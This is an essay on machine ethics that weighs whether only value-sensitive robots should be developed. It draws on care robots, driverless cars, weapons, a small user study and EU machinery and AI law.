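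When a resident refuses tablets in a care home with a nurse on duty, it can be enough for the robot to follow a fixed routine. The robot needs moral judgement to handle the refusal only where nobody can take over.

Their example of weighing people's safety is less convincing. They describe a car that they call a simple moral agent. When a crash is unavoidable, it counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves towards the smaller number because this maximises happiness. Alejandro Rosas, another of Poulsen's co-authors, thinks engineers should program cars to do whatever the law requires in such a crash, with no moral reasoning of their own. If the law required cars to hit as few people as possible, both cars would swerve the same way.

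Suppose a robot is holding a woman's arm as she steps into the bath, and she shouts at it to let go. Its designers foresaw this and made it hold on until a sensor in the bath seat registers her weight. But this time the water is scalding, the robot's grip is keeping her foot in it, and there is no time to fetch anyone. The designers could add a thermometer, but later something else they hadn't foreseen would go wrong. It seems about right that only a value-responsive robot will act acceptably in a job like this, but not in a job like carrying crates, where the robot can slow down and wait.

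### Can people keep robots out of surprising situations?

Machine ethicists also appeal to the unpredictability of complex robots. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that the designers of AlphaGo, Google's Go-playing program, could not predict its next move either. This was not a moral problem, because the program could only play Go.

Roads are harder to restrict than a Go board. Robbins later suggested that people "envelop" AI systems, much as a dishwasher washes dishes inside a closed box where nobody can get in the way. For cars, the box would be a zone with special signs and no pedestrians, cyclists or human drivers. Formosa and Ryan object that everybody outside the zones would be left with human drivers, who may be more dangerous. Even inside a zone, one car could break down in front of another.

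How good this solution is depends on how much the box burdens people. Keeping a medicine robot out of bedrooms at night is a very small burden on the residents, while keeping pedestrians off ordinary streets for the sake of driverless cars would be a large one.

Complexity is also a doubtful reason to add moral reasoning, which is itself complex. If nobody can predict how a robot will behave in new situations, adding another component that learned from examples may not help. Susan and Michael Anderson answer that a learned ethical principle drives all their robot's behaviour, and they have seen it behave ethically in situations they did not anticipate. But their fellow author Alan Winfield described the explicit ethical agents of 2019 as a handful of laboratory prototypes with limited functions. Success in a laboratory is weak evidence that a robot will behave ethically on a busy ward. Winfield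 thinks that if such robots ever became practical, they would need tougher safety certification tests than other robots.

Some machine ethicists say that moral machines are inevitable. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that a machine can be in a morally charged situation without having a moral role. A therapy dog, for example, works among vulnerable people, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics. Similarly, a program called Corti listens to emergency calls and uses the caller's breathing and speech to estimate whether he is at risk of a heart attack, but the human operator decides what to do.

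Fossa thinks Corti proves little, because it only advises human operators. If a city replaced its operators with a program that sent the ambulances itself, the program would take over their moral role along with their work. He seems right, but the city doesn't have to replace its operators. Reiter and colleagues similarly note that people who call moral machines inevitable overlook regulation and public resistance. Even if such machines were inevitable, that would not make them a good idea.

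### Reasons for building some moral machines

The remaining reasons concern benefits that such robots might bring, beginning with public trust. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins ask whether the public is supposed to trust the algorithm, its designers, or the development process. They also find it inconsistent to say both that robots are unpredictable and that people should trust them. Formosa and Ryan think that moral reasoning could raise or lower trust. A weapon that holds back when it detects a child is harder to predict than a simple bomb, which explodes unless it malfunctions. Winfield wants field trials before anybody claims that moral robots earn more trust. In the meantime, he thinks that an elderly person should be able to ask any care robot "why did you just do that?" and get a plain answer, and to ask a moral one what it would do if she fell. Both requirements seem good, and a robot with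 one fixed routine could meet them more easily than a complicated one.

Another proposed benefit is that a moral robot could refuse to take part in wrongdoing. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins doubt that it would know what counts as wrongdoing. In one of their examples, a car that will not start if the driver has been drinking strands a woman who has had a few drinks and needs to escape a violent partner. They also ask whether a robot should fetch an elderly person a fourth glass of wine.

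Defenders of moral machines disagree about whether the robot should bring the wine. Formosa and Ryan say a relative should usually bring it, because people do not normally overrule one another's choices for the sake of health. Poulsen puts well-being ahead of pleasure. The Andersons would have the robot contact the doctor if the doctor has asked to be told about heavy drinking. Erica Neely says it depends on what the robot is for. If it exists only to extend its owner's reach, like a grabber for high shelves, it should bring the wine without judging the request. If its job is to look after its owner's health, it may have reason to refuse, but perhaps not if she is dying and the wine would comfort her. Neely's answer is the most helpful to a designer, but a law that required robots to respond to values would have to specify which of these responses complies.

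Some machine ethicists also hope that robots will reason better than people, since robots do not get tired and need not favour their own group. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that "better" requires a standard, and people disagree about what it should be. Their reply is too sweeping, because people agree about many cases. For example, a robot that never shouts at residents is better in that respect than a carer who does. The reply is stronger in cases like the wine.

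Finally, trying to build moral machines might teach people about morality. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins object that people do not reason by applying ethical theories, so programming a theory will not explain how they reason. Formosa and Ryan point to a principle about refused treatment that the Andersons' program extracted from experts' judgements. The Andersons say nobody had stated this principle before. This is a modest success, but researchers can learn from such robots in a laboratory without any firm selling them.

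Even if all these reasons were good, they would only support building some robots that respond to values, just as the benefits of ambulances only support equipping some vehicles with stretchers.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins call for a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills. A country that adopted both this moratorium and the value-responsive version of the restriction would allow hardly any robots to be sold. Winfield thought the call premature, because in 2019 nobody had begun to develop such robots commercially. It is less premature now that language models can check a robot's instructions against written rules. Although Winfield was replying to the critics, he too was sceptical about using moral robots in the real world.

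Formosa and Ryan want to replace blanket arguments with case-by-case judgements about which moral machines people should use, where, and for what. Reiter and colleagues reviewed ten papers from 2017 to 2024 and found that only Formosa and Ryan openly advocated developing artificial moral agents. Two papers opposed it and seven were neutral, but one reviewer found the papers by following citations, so these counts are only a rough guide to opinion. The case-by-case view still fits the examples best, since the bathing robot needs to respond to values and the crate-carrier does not. Accepting this view means no longer requiring every robot to be value-responsive.

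### What a requirement would cost

A robot that understands what people value could be dangerous if misused. Winfield reports that he and Vanderelst turned an ethical robot into a competitive or aggressive one with a very small change to its software. A robot that can work out what would help someone can often work out what would hurt them. A care robot that can identify which residents are easily frightened would be useful to someone who wanted to frighten them. Criminals who hijacked a simple medicine trolley would learn much less. If the law required every robot to be value-responsive, it would put this ability into millions of machines that do their jobs well without it.

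It may also become harder to say who is responsible for what a robot does. This was the most discussed problem with artificial moral agents in the papers Reiter and colleagues reviewed. Some writers fear a "responsibility gap", in which nobody is fully answerable. Formosa and Ryan reply that regulators can close the gap by making owners or manufacturers liable. They mention a proposal for a compulsory tax or insurance for everyone who uses driverless cars, and compare the owner of an autonomous robot to a dog owner, who may have to answer for a dog she does not fully control.

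Insurance would pay an injured resident, but she might also want a particular person to admit a mistake. The comparison with dogs also understates manufacturers' responsibility, because nobody designed the dog. Still, the difficulty of assigning blame is a better reason to settle liability before a robot goes on sale than to ban responsive robots. A robot with no sensitivity can injure people too, and its maker may be just as keen to blame somebody else.

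People could also lose moral skills that they no longer practise. Poulsen compares this worry to Socrates' complaint that writing would make people forgetful, and says that nobody has shown Socrates was right. Neely expects people to go on making many of their own decisions, just as she does not leave all her arithmetic to a calculator. Formosa and Ryan add that people would still practise these skills with one another, and could even do so in video games.

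None of them considers how people learn a job. A new nurse may learn to handle refusals by dealing with dozens of easy ones, such as a man who takes his tablets once someone has found his glasses. If the robot deals with all of those, her first refusal may come from a frightened woman who thinks the staff are poisoning her. The better the robot is at handling refusals, the less practice she gets. The home could have new nurses do the medicine round without the robot for a few months, though a manager who bought it to save their time might object. Knowing how much skill nurses lose would help, but the dispute has relied mostly on analogies.

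The objection about cost is stronger against requiring robots to be value-sensitive than against researching how to make them so. The philosopher Ryan Tonkens suggested that the billions needed to develop moral machines might do more good in health care or education. Formosa and Ryan answer that nobody makes other fields of research prove that they are the best possible use of money. That is a fair defence of people who want to build such robots, but it does not justify making everyone else build them. If it cost an extra 200 euros to make a 300-euro robot vacuum value-responsive, many people with bad backs would have to keep sweeping, for no clear benefit.

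### Work that a sensitive robot should still leave to people

Restricting development to value-sensitive robots may be too permissive as well as too strict, because it would allow a robot that responds well to values to do a job that no robot should do.

Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe (2015), in *When Should We Use Care Robots?*, approach this question by asking what an activity is for. A goal-directed activity is done mainly for something outside itself, as when surgeons operate to restore a patient's health. A practice-oriented activity is done largely for its own sake. Friends who go out for a drink, for example, are not just exchanging information and relieving their thirst. Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe think people may delegate the goal-directed parts of care to a robot, provided it does not also take over the practice-oriented parts.

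Most care involves both a practical task and a human relationship. Lifting a patient out of bed requires moving her safely, at the right angle and speed. It also lets a nurse look her in the eye, notice that one side of her body seems weaker, and earn the trust needed to ask about embarrassing symptoms later. Because both aspects of the lift are real, Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe want elderly people to decide for themselves what they want from it, at least at home, since some will only want to get to the wheelchair. Residents of nursing homes cannot always have their way, because there are also rules and staff to consider.

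Offering a choice between a robot and a nurse respects the man who hates being held in his pyjamas. But the choice means little if the care home has dismissed the nurse. Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe recognise this danger and say society must keep human help available to people who do not want a machine. They do not say who would pay for it, which will probably decide whether many homes provide it.

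Sometimes one can separate the parts of a task. Nurses who look after children with cancer have to collect urine samples, which can contain toxic drugs from the chemotherapy. The drugs can pass through the skin, and nurses often lack the time to put on protective clothing. Van Wynsberghe designed a hypothetical robot, the "wee-bot", to do only the collecting:

1. The robot travels to the patient's room and waits until a nurse confirms that she is there.
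2. It goes into the bathroom alone and takes the sample from the toilet or a waste container, without touching the child.
3. It comes out and confirms again that the nurse is present.
4. The nurse decides whether to send it to the laboratory or have it analyse the sample itself, and she remains responsible for passing on the result.

The wee-bot is a good counterexample to the view that only value-responsive robots should be developed. It does not need to detect anything about the child's feelings or dignity, but it protects the nurse and leaves her free to focus on the child. In practice, however, a nurse who has no time to put on gloves may not have time to wait outside a bathroom for a robot, and the hospital might soon ask the manufacturer to remove the step that requires a nurse.

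Johanna Seibt, a philosopher at Aarhus University in Denmark, and her colleagues propose a stricter limit. *Integrative Social Robotics Hands-On*, a guide to their approach, Integrative Social Robotics, puts ethical and cultural values ahead of usefulness. The university quotes one of the approach's main principles: "Social robots may only do what humans should but cannot do." Even a robot that is very sensitive to human values might fail this test.

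The word "cannot" makes this principle hard to apply. Nurses can collect urine samples, so the principle, read literally, would forbid the wee-bot even though it spares them a real danger. Perhaps "cannot" should mean "cannot safely". But if it also covers what people cannot do because there are too few of them, a manager could make almost any robot permissible by dismissing staff. The principle would also deny the man in pyjamas his lifting robot, since nurses can lift him. The principle works better as a question for buyers than as a law. Before a home buys a robot to chat to residents, somebody should ask why no person can do it.

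Seibt's group did not want to wait for legislators. *Educational Requirements for Positive Social Robotics* describes policy on social robots as stuck, partly because researchers still lack precise terms for how people react to these robots. Without such terms, it is hard to judge whether a robot friend would weaken people's ability to deal with human friends.

The stakes are far higher with weapons. The roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed a weapon whose software treats the laws of war as constraints, which it can tighten based on the results of its actions but never loosen. Such a weapon would be value-responsive to some degree, and Arkin says that military robots in general would not rape or pillage. Formosa and Ryan, who favour moral machines in many other settings, say that the worries about such weapons are grounds for either an outright ban or very careful thought. The robot may lack accurate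 information about who is a combatant, though better sensors would reduce this problem. Some philosophers also think that sending a machine to kill people disrespects their humanity, an objection that better sensors would not address.

### What users asked for

Few of these arguments come from people who live with robots. For *Users' Perspectives on Value Awareness in Social Robots*, a pilot study presented in 2023, Abbo and Belpaeme asked 17 volunteers from northern Italy, aged 15 to 29, what they would want from a value-aware robot at home. In four focus groups, the volunteers listed household jobs for robots, sketched 12 designs, discussed what could go wrong, and wrote an imaginary tweet about living with the robot.

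Most of them wanted help with the housework. Eight of the 17 tweets described coming home to find that the robot had looked after the house and cooked dinner. Twelve tweets were positive overall. In one of the other five, the owner found the robot asleep in her bed.

The participants' greatest fear was that the robot would break its rules and hurt somebody, and their second greatest was about privacy. They wanted it to know what to keep secret and how to break bad news. For nine of the 12 designs, they wanted a particular person to be in charge. If orders conflicted, two groups wanted the robot to freeze, while one participant suggested that it ask for reasons. For example, if one person told it to clear the table and another told it not to, it could learn that the second wanted to finish his water.

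Abbo and Belpaeme conclude that people are largely unaware that a robot's behaviour might not match their values, and so do not worry about it. That seems a little harsh, since the volunteers did think of robots revealing secrets, which is one kind of mismatch. But they may not have thought of it unprompted, because the facilitator had introduced the subject with the example of a robot that knows what it may tell guests.

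Poulsen mentions a study with 102 participants in which, he says, a care robot that adapted to each user's values proved acceptable and usable. This is mildly encouraging about such robots, but it does not tell us what a 90-year-old would say about a robot that helps her to wash. It also does not show that people want to ban robots that don't adapt to their values. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins point out that people accept phones that track them, which does not make the tracking acceptable.

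### What EU law requires instead

European law sets requirements for particular machines and uses of AI, and most of these requirements concern safety, records and human control. It does not restrict development to value-sensitive robots, under any reading of that restriction.

The Machinery Regulation replaces an older directive from 20 January 2027. A machine whose behaviour evolves by itself must stay within the task and space its maker defined, and people must always be able to correct it to keep it safe. Makers must also consider the psychological stress of working with a machine, as well as the risk of collisions. Where relevant, a self-evolving machine with some autonomy must respond to people appropriately, in words or gestures for example, and tell its operators what it is going to do and why. This provision comes close to requiring value-responsiveness, but a robot could meet all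 these requirements without detecting that somebody's dignity was at stake.

The AI Act already bans some manipulative uses of AI, including systems that exploit a person's age or disability to distort their behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. Someone might try to apply this ban to the robot that learned to offer tablets at six in the morning, but its maker would no doubt argue that taking medicine is not a harm.

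For high-risk systems, the Act requires makers to manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, use suitable data, keep logs and allow for human oversight. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, reports that these duties have been postponed to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act itself lists, such as emotion recognition, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. A care robot that reads emotions from faces could therefore have to meet some of these duties sooner than one that does not.

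The Machinery Regulation excludes weapons, and the AI Act excludes systems used only for military purposes, so neither law covers the machines that cause the most alarm. The laws of war still apply to whoever uses them.

### Four robots

The restriction would have very different effects on different robots. The table shows what each would have to do in order to pass.

| Robot | If "value-sensitive" means value-designed | If it means value-embodying | If it means value-responsive |
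|---|---|---|---|
| Robot vacuum | Its makers consider pets, noise and the floor plan that it stores. | In normal use, it does not hurt the cat or leak the floor plan. | It recognises, for example, that its noise is ruining an important phone call. |
| Factory arm | Its makers ask the workers about the pace of work as well as the fence. | The fence and the switch prevent injuries. | It detects which of the workers' values are at stake and adjusts. |
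| Care robot | Its makers consult residents, staff and visitors. | Its routine protects residents' health and leaves the choice with them. | It treats a considered refusal differently from a confused one. |
| Weapon | Its makers consult widely, including people who live near possible targets. | It reliably serves the value that its makers chose, such as protecting their own soldiers. | It holds fire when it detects that civilians are in danger. |

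A vacuum that fell silent during phone calls, an example Abbo and Belpaeme gave their volunteers, would be pleasant to own, but it would be absurd to ban vacuums that don't. The vacuum that startled Scheutz's cat needs a sensor that detects weight on its lid, and its makers would probably have thought of this if somebody had asked them about pets. A short, cheap design process and a decent test would therefore prevent most problems with vacuums.

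It is unclear whether a factory arm would meet the value-responsive restriction. Some arms now work without a fence and slow down when a person comes near. If slowing down counts as responding to the value of safety, the restriction is so easy to satisfy that a lift door with a sensor would pass. If it doesn't count, because the arm only measures distance, the restriction bans a machine that may be perfectly safe. Legislators would do better to require that the arm not injure anyone and leave the method to the engineers.

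Whether the care robot needs to be value-sensitive depends on its task. A robot that brings tablets while a nurse is on duty can manage with a good routine and a button that calls her. A robot that bathes people has to respond to them, because a mistake can injure somebody before help comes. The home should therefore not let a robot bathe people until it has passed tests of how it responds. This rule is narrower than allowing only value-sensitive robots to be developed, but it keeps what was right in the argument for that restriction. It also applies whenever the same robot gets a new task, so an inspector would have to approve bathing separately from the medicine round.

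The value-responsive restriction would rightly rule out a gun that fires at anything that moves. A rule requiring only that weapons embody a value would allow such a gun, since it might protect the soldiers behind it very reliably. But a weapon could pass all three tests and still be one that nobody should build. Its makers might have consulted everyone, and it might hold fire whenever it detected a child. If it is wrong to let a machine decide to kill a soldier, making the machine more sensitive to values will not make it right, and the law would have to ban such weapons explicitly.
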